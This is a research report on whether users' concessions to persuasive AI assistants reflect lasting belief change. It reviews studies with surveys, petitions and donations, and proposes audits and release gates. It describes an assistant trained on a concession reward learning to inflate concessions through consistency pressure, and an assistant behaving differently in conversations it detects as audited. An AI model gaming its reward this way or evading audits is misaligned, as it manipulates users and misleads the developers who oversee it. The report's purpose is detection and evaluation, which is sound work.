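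The two studies also differ in ways that could affect how quickly the effects fade. The one-month figure comes from conversations with GPT-4o, which used a variety of persuasive strategies. The 2026 study used several newer models, all instructed to supply information, and its conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, compared with an average of 9 in the GPT-4o study. Its effects may have lasted longer. To find out, researchers would have to follow up on one set of conversations at several delays.

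Velez and colleagues came closest to this. The effect on attitudes to social media was 0.17 standard deviations in the first survey, 0.10 after three weeks, 0.06 to 0.08 between five and eight weeks, and 0.03 after nine. A single half-life of about four weeks fits all these estimates within their margins of error. But each has a standard error of about 0.04, so a quick fall followed by a plateau would fit nearly as well. The first survey also ran during the week or so when the instruction was active, so some people may have answered it days after their chat. If much of the fading happens in the first few days, the survey would have missed some of it, making the half-life look longer.

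These calculations are a poor basis for extrapolation. A developer who measures 40% after one month and assumes a constant half-life would predict about 6% after three months, while the two-part curve predicts 30%.

### Why conspiracy beliefs may hold their change

Belief in conspiracy theories hardly recovered. Costello and colleagues estimated that average belief changed by 0.03 points between the immediate rating and the two-month follow-up, with a confidence interval of about 2.3 points either way, which is only a seventh of the immediate effect. If these beliefs had recovered as quickly as policy attitudes did in the 2025 experiments, only about a sixth of the effect would have remained.

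The chatbot may have had a lasting effect because it answered each person's own reasons. *When Information Affects Attitudes* describes experiments testing this idea on political attitudes. A language model asked people for the belief most central to their attitude, then wrote a factual argument against either that belief or a relevant one they had not mentioned. Both kinds of argument weakened the belief they addressed, and it was still weaker a week later. But arguments against the central belief changed the overall attitude more and for longer. A person who has lost only a minor reason still has the major ones to return to.

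This can't be the whole explanation, because the AI in Corbett and Tangen's study also responded to people's own reasons, and its effect still shrank by about two fifths in two months. Corbett and Tangen suggest that the conversation may have made the correction feel clear and easy to accept without changing how people thought about the subject. They also argue that misconceptions about psychology are isolated errors, while conspiracy theories belong to a network of connected beliefs. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, belief in other conspiracy theories also fell, whereas correcting one psychological misconception didn't affect the others. Changes in several connected beliefs may reinforce each other, though neither study tested this.

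The kind of question probably matters too. Whether the moon landing was faked is a question of fact, and a good rebuttal remains relevant for as long as people remember it. Opinions about taxes or immigration combine facts with values and loyalties, and people hear new arguments about them every week. The social media experiment offers a small hint that this difference matters. After eight weeks, people who had talked with the positive chatbot were still less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, by about 0.1 standard deviations, while the effect on the overall index was no longer distinguishable from zero. But this was one question out of five, and the difference was no longer significant a week later.

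By this reasoning, the claim that a car-free centre would ruin its shops should fall in between. It is a prediction about facts, but people's feelings about driving affect how they answer, and local newspapers may keep repeating one side.

### Telling forgetting from pretence

Suppose the same number of users say "you're right" to each of three assistants. Before the chat, every group's average rating of the claim about shops is 80, and the control group's average stays at 80 throughout.

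| Assistant | Just after | Three months later | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79 | 79 | Most of the concessions were verbal-only |
| B | 65 | 77 | Beliefs changed briefly, or people gave answers to please the researchers |
| C | 65 | 68 | Most of the change lasted |

With assistant A, the private ratings never changed, so the follow-up adds little, though it could still show that some people changed their minds later, after thinking the argument over. With assistant C, the main remaining doubt is whether people recognised the survey as the researchers' and again gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

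Assistant B's result is difficult to interpret. The fading could mean that people never meant what they said, but sincere beliefs also fade, for instance after a talk with a friend who owns a shop. In the study by Corbett and Tangen, the people who read the textbook passage had nobody to concede to, yet the effect on their beliefs, measured against the neutral group, fell from 26.8 to 12.5 points in two months, so 47% of it remained. If insincere concessions were the main cause of the fading, the effect of the AI conversation should have faded faster than that, but it didn't.

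What people remember of a conversation is a poor test of whether their change of mind lasted. In a second experiment, Sheen found that people who remembered their conversation with the AI more vividly had changed their attitudes more, but that remembering the argument accurately made no difference. People can apparently keep a conclusion after forgetting the reasons for it, so failing to recall the argument doesn't show that they have gone back to their old view. Vivid memory isn't a reliable sign either, since changing someone's mind may be what made the conversation memorable.

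A better test is to show people the argument again. At the follow-up, a random half of each group would read two neutral sentences about deliveries and customers who come on foot, and then everyone would rate the claim. Suppose reading them lowers the average rating from 80 to 76 in the control group, where most people have not heard the argument before, and from 77 to 67 among people who talked with assistant B. The drop is 6 points larger in the second group, which suggests that many of them had once found the argument convincing and had since forgotten it. If they had only pretended to be convinced, the reminder should have lowered their ratings by less than 4 points, because they would already have heard the argument and rejected it.

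The reminder shouldn't mention the earlier chat, and ideally the survey should come from the polling company described in the previous section. Otherwise people might lower their ratings to match what they remember telling the assistant. Under the usual assumptions, detecting a 6-point difference between the two effects takes about 280 respondents in each of the four half-groups. None of the follow-ups in the table seems to have included such a reminder, so they show how much of each effect remained but not why the rest disappeared.

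## Checking what people do

People lose nothing by keeping up a pretence in a survey, even long after the chat. Researchers can therefore also offer them a chance to act on what they conceded by giving up some money, time or privacy, and record whether they take it.

### Choosing the action

People who accept the conceded claim must be clearly more likely to take the action than people who reject the claim. Buying a bicycle is a poor test of whether someone still thinks closing the city centre to cars would ruin its shops, because most people who buy bicycles have other reasons. The action should also require some sacrifice. A website, shop or payment system should record it, so that nobody has to ask people what they did.

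| Conceded claim | Action | Cost | Record | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual: "The shops would survive a ban on cars" | Buying a £1 ticket that pays £2 if most shops in a named city survived its ban | £1 if wrong | Payments in the study | Some people dislike gambling |
| Policy: "The council should close the centre to cars" | Signing a real petition | Name, email address and time | Petition website | People who already agreed may sign |
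| Personal advice: "I should cycle to work" | Paying £5 towards a week's bicycle hire | £5 | Hire company | The route may be dangerous |

The ticket's price determines which changes of belief the ticket can detect. For someone who cares only about the average payout, a £1 ticket is worth buying if they think the chance that most shops survived is above 50%. A user who moves from 20% to 40% would refuse it both before and after the chat. At 60p the ticket is worth buying above 30%, so the same user would refuse it before the chat and buy it afterwards.

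A pilot study helps to find a suitable cost. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored. When they told the chatbot to promote these, 61.2% of its users chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used the search page. Everyone could then keep their book or exchange it for cash. In the pilot, almost everyone took the cash when it was $2, which would have made the groups impossible to tell apart. When it was $1, about 35% kept the book.

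In the main experiment, between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept their book, and the groups did not differ significantly. If the extra 38.8% who chose a sponsored book had only been going along with the chatbot and had all taken the dollar, about 21% of the whole group would have kept their book, assuming 35% of the others did. Many of that extra 38.8% must therefore have wanted the book they chose, as Salvi and colleagues also argue, though the experiment could have missed a smaller number who didn't.

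Researchers should also let people act on either side of the question. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested a Google model with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some people discussed a policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, while a control group read one-sided information cards. Depending on the topic, participants could then sign a petition, donate part of a bonus, stake a bonus on their investment strategy or give up money for a trial of the supplement. But the researchers showed each person only the petition that matched their final rating, so someone who had changed their rating out of politeness never saw the petition they preferred. Showing both petitions, in random order, would have let people contradict their survey answer.

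The assistant shouldn't offer the action itself, for the same reason that it shouldn't collect the ratings.

### Promises and payments

Promises are the easiest concessions to compare with actions because they specify what the person should do. The best-known data come from conversations between people. In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) paired up online workers and asked one person in each pair to persuade the other to donate part of their pay to Save the Children. Afterward, each person privately typed in the amount they wanted to donate.

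Wang and colleagues annotated 300 conversations, in which 236 people agreed to donate. Of these, 88 gave nothing, 22 gave less than they had promised and 7 gave more. The other 119, about half, apparently kept their word. Those who gave nothing and those who gave less were 37% and 9% of the 236, although the paper reports 43% and 11%. A reward of one point per promise would have totalled 236 points, although only 148 of these people gave anything.

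The procedure probably encouraged empty promises. Each person had to complete at least ten turns, and the researchers encouraged pairs to continue until they reached an agreement, so promising money was a way to finish the task. The sums were also small. In one published conversation, the pair agreed to give 30 cents each. People may be more careful about promising larger amounts, or more inclined to back out of paying them. Some people may also have meant their promise and changed their minds when they saw the text box, so a broken promise doesn't prove insincerity.

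In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) used a language model to label the tone of every reply in all 1,017 conversations. People who wrote more positively and showed more interest were more likely to donate. Among those who donated, however, neither positivity nor interest had a significant linear correlation with the amount (r = 0.03 and r = 0.00).

### The petition experiments

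*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether AI can get people to act. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, leading AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions. Each experiment used eight petitions, on subjects such as electoral reform, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. A control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average.

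After the chat, a survey asked whether the person wanted to sign the petition. Those who said yes could open a separate page, where they had to enter their first name, last name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and click a sign button. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only people who completed every step, not everyone who said they would sign. The researchers sent the names to the petition website without storing them, so they presumably couldn't check whether some were false.

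| Effect of the persuasive chat | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Directing charity money to the petition's organisation instead of another charity | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Share of own bonus donated to the organisation | +4.9 points | – |
| Clicks to raise money for the organisation, out of 100 | +2.3 | – |

The effects on signing are large and clear. The effect on clicking is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

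The signatures still don't show that the signers had changed their minds. They signed a few minutes after an AI had urged them to, so some could have done it just to please the AI or the researchers. The second experiment also compared eight persuasion strategies. One instructed the model to lead people through increasingly specific commitments, from values they shared with the campaign to an explicit pledge. This raised signing by 20.6 points, more than the average strategy did. An assistant rewarded for concessions during training could easily learn something similar, since each step toward the pledge is a concession. It might then get more concessions and more signatures by making people feel they ought to be consistent, without giving them a better reason to believe anything.

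### Do the same conversations change minds and get signatures?

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured support for the petitions before and after the chat. If people signed because they had changed their minds, the versions of the AI that increased support most should usually have obtained the most signatures. In the first experiment, which tested 15 versions made by combining five models with three kinds of instruction, the correlation between a version's effect on support and its effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

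Correlations based on so few points are very uncertain. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval is to transform the correlation r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of points. For r = 0.05 and n = 15, z is 0.050 and its standard error is 0.289. The 95% interval for z therefore runs from −0.516 to 0.616. Converting these limits back into correlations gives −0.47 to 0.55. For r = 0.18 and n = 8, the interval is −0.60 to 0.79.

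The experiments are therefore compatible with a negative relationship, no relationship, or a fairly strong positive one. Random error in the estimated effects also tends to pull correlations towards zero. The researchers tested whether the eight strategies differed in their effects on signing and got a statistic of 22.4, compared with about 7 expected by chance alone. This suggests that around 69% of the variation between the strategies was real, since (22.4 − 7)/22.4 = 0.69. Error in the signing effects alone would then reduce a true correlation of 0.6 to an observed correlation of about 0.5 (0.6 × √0.69), and error in the effects on support would reduce it further.

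The effects of particular instructions are better evidence that changing minds and getting signatures are different tasks. In the first experiment, telling the AI to give information about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, while a variety of other instructions raised it by 0.07. But signing rose by about 12 points with the information instruction and about 13 with the others. In the second experiment, the same strategy had the largest effect on attitudes and the smallest effect on signing, 16.2 points. A developer who chose a version of an assistant by its effect on belief could therefore pick one that is comparatively bad at getting people to act, and vice versa.

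These comparisons are between kinds of conversation, so they don't show whether the individuals who changed their minds were the ones who signed. They could be the same people within every version of the AI even if the correlation across versions were zero. Checking concessions requires matching each person's concession to their own later action.

### Acting without changing one's mind

Hackenburg and colleagues found a likely reason for the mismatch when they separated people who already supported a petition from everyone else. The chats changed attitudes mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mostly among those who did. This analysis was exploratory, but a further check indicated that the result was not merely due to supporters having little room left on the scale to become more favourable.

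Someone who already wants electoral reform may never have seen a petition about it, and may need only a prompt and a few minutes to sign one. Someone who opposes it may soften considerably during the chat and still not want to sign. Political scientists make the same distinction between persuasion, which changes people's views, and mobilisation, which gets them to act on views they already have.

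Mobilisation can make a concession check look much better than it should. In this invented example, an assistant and a control conversation each have 1,000 users, and everyone can then sign a petition for closing the city centre to cars:

| Belief before the chat | Users in each group | Signed after control | Signed after assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shops would be ruined | 600 | 12 | 24 |
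| The shops would survive | 400 | 80 | 180 |

Signatures rise from 92 to 204, or 11.2 percentage points, but 100 of the 112 extra signatures come from people who never thought the shops would be ruined and so had nothing to concede. Among people who held the disputed belief at baseline, the effect is only 2 points. Researchers should report the action separately for that group.

People can also change their minds without acting differently. In the health studies by Akbulut and colleagues, 55% of the people who initially preferred the other supplement switched after talking with a model instructed to manipulate them, compared with 46% after reading the cards. But 11.0% of all the people who talked with this model gave up money for a trial, compared with 9.7% of the card readers, a difference that chance could easily explain.

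The small difference in purchases is weak evidence of whether the switches were sincere. People who initially preferred the other supplement made up just under half of the group, so the extra switchers were about 4% of the whole group. If one in ten of these extra switchers bought a trial, purchases would rise by 0.4 percentage points, but the margin of error was about 2.6 points either way. The researchers also seem to have counted a trial of whichever supplement the person finally chose. If so, someone who would have bought their first choice but switched and bought the other added nothing to the total. Recording which supplement people bought would have been more informative than recording only whether they bought one.

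Studies that measure rare actions need very large samples because a change in belief leads few people to act. If a chat changes the minds of 10% of users and 5% of those then sign a petition they would otherwise have ignored, signing rises by half a percentage point. A choice that splits people about evenly, such as one between two equally attractive charities, shows the change more readily. A person's failure to sign, donate or buy something is weak evidence that their concession was only verbal if most believers wouldn't do it either.

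### A second chance to donate

Most of these actions took place immediately after the chat. The study by Hackenburg and colleagues that compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers also included an experiment that measured donations twice, months apart.

In this experiment, 2,888 people talked with Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 canvassers, or, as a control, an AI that discussed a neutral subject. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Participants didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI. Afterwards they could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group (95% confidence interval 16.6 to 26.0), while the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6).

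About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus and the same choice, and could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers. The AI's advantage over the canvassers had fallen from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence (confidence interval −2.2 to 5.0). Even the top of that interval is only about a third of the original gap, so most of the advantage had disappeared.

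A small lasting effect on donations is still possible. In the study's other experiments, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk to 14% of its original size after five to ten months. If its effect on donations shrank as much, about 3 pence would remain. The control group originally had only 341 people, and the margin of error for the AI's effect was already 4.7 pence. Fewer people answered the follow-up, so an effect of 3 pence would be very hard to detect.

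As with ratings that fade, the cause could be pretence or forgetting, but people may also have felt that one donation was enough. Researchers could test the last explanation by asking a random half of the participants only once, months after the chat. If these people give more than the control group while those who have already donated don't, the earlier request has probably hidden a lasting effect.

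### What people would post

Public actions have a further complication, because people care what others will think of them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people talk with an AI that was instructed to argue for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. In one experiment, 1,272 people also wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the chat, and rated how likely they would be to share it. For ethical reasons, nobody published anything, so the result is weaker evidence than a signature because people still had to report what they would do.

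Five language models classified each post by which side it took. The researchers counted the people on each side who rated their chance of sharing their post above 50%. After the AI argued against the theory, the proportion willing to post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion willing to post against it rose by 22.2 points.

Promoting the theory had much less effect on posts, although it strongly affected private beliefs. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 17.1 points when it argued against the theory. But promotion raised the share of people willing to post in favour by only 8.8 percentage points, a rise that was not quite statistically significant. The results for Grok 4 were similar, and Gemini 3 Pro had no clear effect on posts in favour. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and often argued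 against them instead, so people became less willing to post in favour.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about what they share than about what they believe, partly because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. Changes in belief correlated with changes in what people were willing to share, at 0.41 when the AI promoted the theory and 0.34 when it argued against it. These correlations are well below 1, even allowing for random error in both measures. The two kinds of conversation also differed just as much in their effects on sharing among people whose private belief had not moved towards the AI's position.

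The last finding matters most for checking concessions, because an assistant may convince a user that a claim is embarrassing to repeat without convincing them that it is false. For example, a user could stop posting that a car-free centre would ruin the shops, because they now expect to lose the argument, but still rate the claim at 80 in a private survey.

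## Comparing concessions with the outside measures

Researchers join the coded transcripts to the survey answers to find out how many concessions reflect real belief change. Each user gets one row of data with the class of their final concession, the claim they conceded, whether the assistant asked for the concession, their ratings, and the version of the assistant they used.

These data can be used to test whether a user's concession shows that they changed their mind, and whether a version of the assistant that obtains more concessions also changes more minds. The answers can differ, as in Kelman's experiment, where pupils who agreed changed their views more, but the incentive that drew the most agreement did not produce the most change.

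### Does a concession show that this user changed their mind?

In an invented example, 1,000 users believe that closing the city centre to cars would ruin its shops, and they discuss the claim with an assistant. Coders count qualified shifts and full reversals as concessions. The researchers then count how many ratings fell by at least 10 points.

| | Fell by 10 points or more | Did not | Total |
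|---|---|---|---|
| Conceded | 96 | 204 | 300 |
| Did not concede | 154 | 546 | 700 |

Of the 300 concessions, 204 (68%) appeared to be verbal-only, but ratings also move by chance. If the difference between two ratings from someone who hasn't changed their mind has a standard deviation of 10 points, about 16% of unmoved people's ratings will still drop by 10 points or more. That share rises to about 30% when the baseline comes days earlier, under the values assumed in earlier sections (a standard deviation of 25 and a correlation of 0.7).

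The control group shows how often this happens, because nobody argued with them about the shops. Suppose 16% of them dropped by 10 points or more. Then, among users who conceded,

observed share = true share × hit rate + (1 − true share) × 0.16

where the hit rate is the chance that someone who really changed their mind shows a drop of at least 10 points. If real changes are 20 points, the hit rate is 84%. The observed share is 96/300, or 32%, so the true share is (0.32 − 0.16)/(0.84 − 0.16), or 24%, give or take about 8 percentage points for sampling error. About 76% of the concessions were therefore verbal-only.

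Among users who did not concede, the same correction reduces the share who really changed their minds from 22% to 9%. That is about 62 people, compared with 71 among those who conceded, so nearly half of the users who changed their minds never said so.

The estimated share of concessions that were verbal-only depends heavily on how far people move when they really change their minds. It is about 53% if they move 10 points, which gives a hit rate of 50%, and about 81% if they move 40 points, which gives a hit rate of nearly 100%. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate a claim after every message from GPT-5. An algorithm sorted 84 people into a group of 44 who moved by about 4 points on average and a group of 40 who moved by about 44 points on average. This is some evidence for the higher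 estimate, although the algorithm would have produced two groups even if the changes had varied smoothly.

The correction also assumes that people who concede give ratings no noisier than everyone else's. People who are unsure of their opinions may well concede more readily and rate less consistently. If so, more of the 96 drops came from chance than the correction estimates. Researchers should therefore also report the average change among users who conceded, since random error largely cancels out in an average.

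When a study has no control group, movement away from the chatbot's position gives a rough idea of the noise. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports 93 conversations with a chatbot that sometimes adapted to people's physiological signals. Attitudes moved towards the chatbot's position in 37 conversations, away from it in 12, and not at all in 44. If random shifts are equally common in both directions, they could account for about 12 of the 37 apparent successes. They would account for fewer if some of the people who moved away had really hardened their views.

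A single cut-off also treats all concessions alike. Wu and colleagues distinguish a belief switch (changing sides) from a belief shift (becoming more or less convinced). Someone who concedes completely should have switched, so a user who writes "I was wrong, the shops would survive" but moves only from 90 to 75 has overstated the change. The same movement would fit a qualified concession, which claims only a shift.

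The donation promises that Wang and colleagues recorded allow a rough comparison with real data, using payments instead of ratings. Of the 236 people who promised to donate, 148 (63%) gave something. The other 64 people in the annotated conversations made no promise. If the donation rate in the annotated conversations was the same as in the full collection, 54%, then about 13 of those 64 (20%) also gave. A promise therefore helped predict whether someone would donate.

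### Why conceding may not cause the change

Getting more users to concede might not change more minds, even if users who concede change their beliefs more than users who don't. As with Kelman's pupils, the researchers did not randomly choose who would concede, and open-minded people are likely both to concede and to change their minds.

Suppose half of 100 users are open-minded. The assistant's arguments lower these 50 users' ratings by 10 points whether or not they concede, and 25 of them concede. The other 50 users don't change their ratings, but 5 of them concede to be polite. Ratings fall by an average of 8.3 points among the 30 users who conceded and 3.6 points among the 70 who didn't. Conceding appears to lower ratings by almost 5 points, although it had no effect on anyone's rating.

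In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found this kind of selection among Reddit users they invited to talk with a chatbot after moderators had removed the users' toxic comments. Users who had been more toxic beforehand were more likely to have hostile conversations, so those who talked pleasantly with the bot may have had less to improve.

Adjusting for the baseline rating and for traits such as openness accounts only for differences that researchers have measured. To estimate the effect of conceding, they have to randomize something that makes people concede, such as a final request for agreement. The two-by-two table is useful even without randomization, because researchers can count verbal-only concessions without knowing what caused the other changes.

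### How accurately transcripts predict change

No published study seems to report how accurately users' concessions predict changes in their private ratings. Several studies have tested related predictions, and most of the high accuracies were for predicting another judgement about the text.

*How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) tests linear probes, simple classifiers that work from a language model's internal activity. On one dataset, the probes were 91% accurate at identifying whether a single reply showed persuasion and 95% accurate for whole conversations. Most of the conversations were labelled as successful persuasion, so a classifier could do well by usually predicting persuasion. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) reports that a judge model's scores agreed well with deltas on ChangeMyView, but deltas are themselves public concessions.

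Predicting even a delta is much harder without seeing how the poster responded. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) showed eight language models a post and one reply to it, and asked whether the reply would change the poster's view. Half of the replies had earned a delta, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models were right 54% to 59% of the time, and GPT-5.5 was the most accurate. A developer therefore can't replace the survey by asking a model whether the assistant's arguments look convincing.

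Petrova and colleagues predicted real donations from how positive and interested people sounded and whether the persuader had used guilt or offered something in return. Their model had an AUC of 0.67, meaning it had a 67% chance of scoring a randomly chosen donor above a randomly chosen non-donor. Guessing would give 0.5. A model that used only the persuader's broad categories of strategy had an AUC of 0.58. People's writing does contain information about what they will do, but not enough to tell reliably which individuals will donate.

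Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, came closest to comparing transcripts with survey answers. They had GPT-4o argue against people's views on 50 topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to use GPS trackers. GPT-4.1 labelled changes of stance from one user message to the next, and human reviewers judged about 90% of its labels correct. In the transcripts, people changed their stance fairly often early in the conversation and less often later.

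The surveys showed little sign that the chat had changed people's opinions. On a five-point scale, people moved by an average of 0.87 points in either direction after using the standard chatbot, compared with 0.75 after reading an opposing statement. The difference was 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.22 to 0.46. The changes in the transcripts may still have been sincere. The comparison group had also read a counterargument, and measuring movement in either direction counts random error as change. People may also have wavered during the chat and then returned to their original view.

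The chatbot changed its stance more than the people did, by 1.19 points. A judge that only checks whether the user and the assistant agree at the end could therefore credit the user with a concession that the assistant made.

Carrillo and colleagues have published 3,080 conversations that other researchers could use to test a coding scheme. After each one, participants rated how much their opinion had changed. But they didn't rate a specific claim beforehand, and the study had no control conversation. The website also prompted them to challenge the assistant, so concessions may be rarer than in ordinary chats.

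### Does a higher concession rate mean more belief change?

To study the version-level question, researchers randomly assign users to different versions of the assistant or to a control conversation. In an invented example, each group has 1,000 users, and version B is version A after training that rewards it when users concede.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who conceded | 20% | 45% |
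| Belief change against control | 5.0 points | 5.2 points |
| Belief change per concession | 25 points | 11.6 points |

Belief change per concession is the average effect on all users divided by the share who conceded. For version A, this is 5.0/0.20 = 25. Users who conceded changed by an average of 25 if nobody else changed, and by less if some users changed without conceding.

The fall from 25 to 11.6 points suggests inflation, meaning that each concession now represents less belief change. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the fall. With a standard deviation of 25 and a correlation of 0.7, the 95% confidence intervals are about 17 to 33 points for version A and 8 to 15 for version B. If version B's concessions had represented as much change as version A's, version B would have shifted belief by 5.0 × 0.45/0.20, or 11.25 points. The actual shift was about 6 points smaller, with an interval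 of roughly 2.6 to 9.5.

Version B obtained 25 more concessions per 100 users than version A but shifted belief by only 0.2 points more, or 0.8 points per extra concession. The interval for that ratio runs from about −5.5 to 7 points, and even 7 points is much less than version A's average.

The result shows that the concession rate greatly exaggerates version B's improvement. A developer who looked only at the transcripts would have thought version B was more than twice as persuasive. Its effect on belief is about the same, so the result doesn't show that version B is worse at changing minds.

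An effect of about 11 points would show no inflation in version B, but it would also be a remarkable improvement. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 experiments that having a conversation instead of reading a single AI-written message added only 2.9 points with GPT-4o and 3.6 with GPT-4.5. A concession rate that more than doubles during training is therefore suspicious even before anyone runs a survey. An effect of 8 points would indicate both more real persuasion and more inflation.

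The extra concessions to version B could also be sincere if it only encouraged people to say what they already thought. For example, 45% of users might have changed their minds by about 11 points under both versions, but fewer than half of them said so to version A. Then the users who didn't concede to version A should have moved about 3.4 points more on average than the control group. If they hardly moved, this explanation fails, because random assignment makes them similar to the users who made the extra concessions to version B. Researchers should also make a separate two-by-two table for each version, to see whether concessions to version B come with smaller drops in the ratings.

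Foote and colleagues made a similar comparison, but measured behaviour instead of belief. After many users found their first set of chatbots condescending, they wrote new instructions that made the bots more casual and encouraged people to reflect. The share of conversations in which users reflected on their behaviour rose from 12% to 34%, while the share with hostility fell from 29% to 11%. Yet neither set of chatbots detectably reduced toxic commenting over about the next month, compared with people who had agreed to take part but had no conversation. Users who reflected also did not improve more than other users.

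Better transcripts didn't guarantee better behaviour, but this is weaker evidence of inflation than it appears. Reflection is a broader category than concession and included people who cheerfully admitted to being toxic. The researchers also changed the invitation. About 20% of those invited accepted the first version, which mentioned their removed comment, and 9% accepted the second, which asked more generally how they used Reddit, so the second group may have been more reflective from the start. People who sincerely want to be more civil can also still lose their temper a week later.

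*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with three kinds of chatbot. After talking with one that opposed their view, 59% of people changed their opinion, compared with 33% after talking with one that reinforced it. But when participants then talked with other people, those who had used the opposing chatbot expressed agreement in only 31% of conversation rounds, compared with 49% for those who had used the reinforcing one. These were agreements with other people, not concessions to the chatbot, so the finding shows only that agreeable language can be a bad guide to which version changed more opinions.

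A measure that predicts one outcome well across versions may not predict another. In the first petition experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, versions whose users reported learning more also increased support for the petitions more, with a correlation of 0.87 across 15 versions. In the second experiment, the correlation between reported learning and the effect on signing was −0.16 across eight strategies. The first correlation may be somewhat inflated, because people reported their learning and support in the same survey. A developer who wants to use concessions to predict both belief and action would need to test them against each separately.

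### Other explanations for a mismatch

A concession without a drop in the rating isn't always insincere, and the concession rate can also miss real changes.

| Possible explanation | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The survey asked about another claim | The user conceded that the air would be cleaner | Have coders record the exact claim conceded |
| The concession was narrow | The user accepted only that vans could deliver before ten | Analyse each class of concession separately and ask about the sub-point |
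| The rating had no room to fall | The user started at 5 | Analyse users who started above 50 |
| The user changed their mind back | The user conceded early, then objected again | Code the final position and collect some ratings during the chat |
| The user thought it over later | The rating was 79 after the chat and 65 two weeks later | Compare delayed ratings with the control group's |
| The user changed without conceding | The user wrote "not convinced", but the rating fell from 80 to 60 | Compare users who didn't concede with the control group |

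Ceiling effects can also hide change at the top of the scale. Someone who is completely certain may rate a claim at 100, become slightly less certain, and still choose 100. Asking how much evidence would change their mind could reveal a difference that the slider misses.

In Moore and colleagues' results, the people whose views changed most tended to change early and then partly revert. An early concession could therefore have been sincere when the user wrote it, even if the user later changed their mind back and gave a rating after the chat that was close to the baseline. Asking everyone for a rating after each message would test this, but it would also repeatedly remind them of their earlier answers. A better approach is to ask only a random subset and check whether their final ratings differ from everyone else's.

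A user might concede politely, think about the argument for two weeks and then lower their rating to 65. Their concession was verbal-only when they made it, even though the conversation eventually changed their mind. Delayed reflection is a good explanation only if the gap between the assistant group and the control group grows after the immediate rating.

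## Using the checks to train an assistant

If concessions stop reflecting belief change, a developer could train the assistant on private ratings instead. But reinforcement learning needs thousands of scores quickly, while a follow-up survey gives one noisy answer per person after weeks. Developers therefore have to use surveys sparingly, either to check the results of training or to build faster scores that predict survey answers.

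### Speed, price and noise

As calculated earlier, detecting a 3-point effect takes about 555 people per group, while detecting the 1.2 points that might remain after a month takes about 4,960 recruits per group. If participants receive £3 for the first session and £1 for the follow-up, an experiment with an assistant group and a control group costs:

| | Immediate rating only | With a follow-up after a month |
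|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 1,110 | 9,920 |
| People who answer the last survey | 1,110 | 6,940 |
| Payments | £3,330 | £36,700 |

The follow-up multiplies the price by eleven, and the developer learns about only one version of the assistant, while training produces a slightly different version at every step. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small persuaders for 100 steps against a simulated listener. If each step instead used 256 conversations with people, 100 steps would require 25,600 participants and cost £76,800, even without follow-ups. If each step had to wait a month for delayed ratings, the training would last more than eight years, whereas a model that counts concessions could score 256 transcripts in minutes. A developer could collect all the conversations at once and make many updates from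 them, but the later updates would rely on conversations with an outdated version of the assistant.

Private ratings are also a noisy reward for any single conversation. Under the same assumptions, the part of a later rating that can't be predicted from the baseline has a standard deviation of about 18 points. Suppose a developer tries two styles of reply on one user each, and one style moves beliefs by 5 points while the other doesn't move them at all. The better style would earn the higher reward only 58% of the time, or 53% if the ratings are collected at a follow-up when 2 of the 5 points remain. For a 95% chance of ranking the styles correctly, the developer would need to average about 69 users per style with immediate ratings and 431 with delayed ones. This noise averages out, so it doesn't bias what the assistant learns, but it makes learning slow and expensive.

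### Audits and release gates

Developers can avoid most of this cost by keeping surveys out of training. In an audit, they survey a random sample of users and compare their ratings with the concessions in their chats. A release gate is a test a new version must pass before the public can use it.

The developer should choose which conversations to audit before they begin and give the assistant no sign of which ones they are, or it could learn to behave differently in them. In ordinary use, the developer can get a comparison by randomly assigning users to the new or the previous version of the assistant. Control conversations are hardly practical there, because they would mean refusing an answer to someone who has asked about car-free shopping streets.

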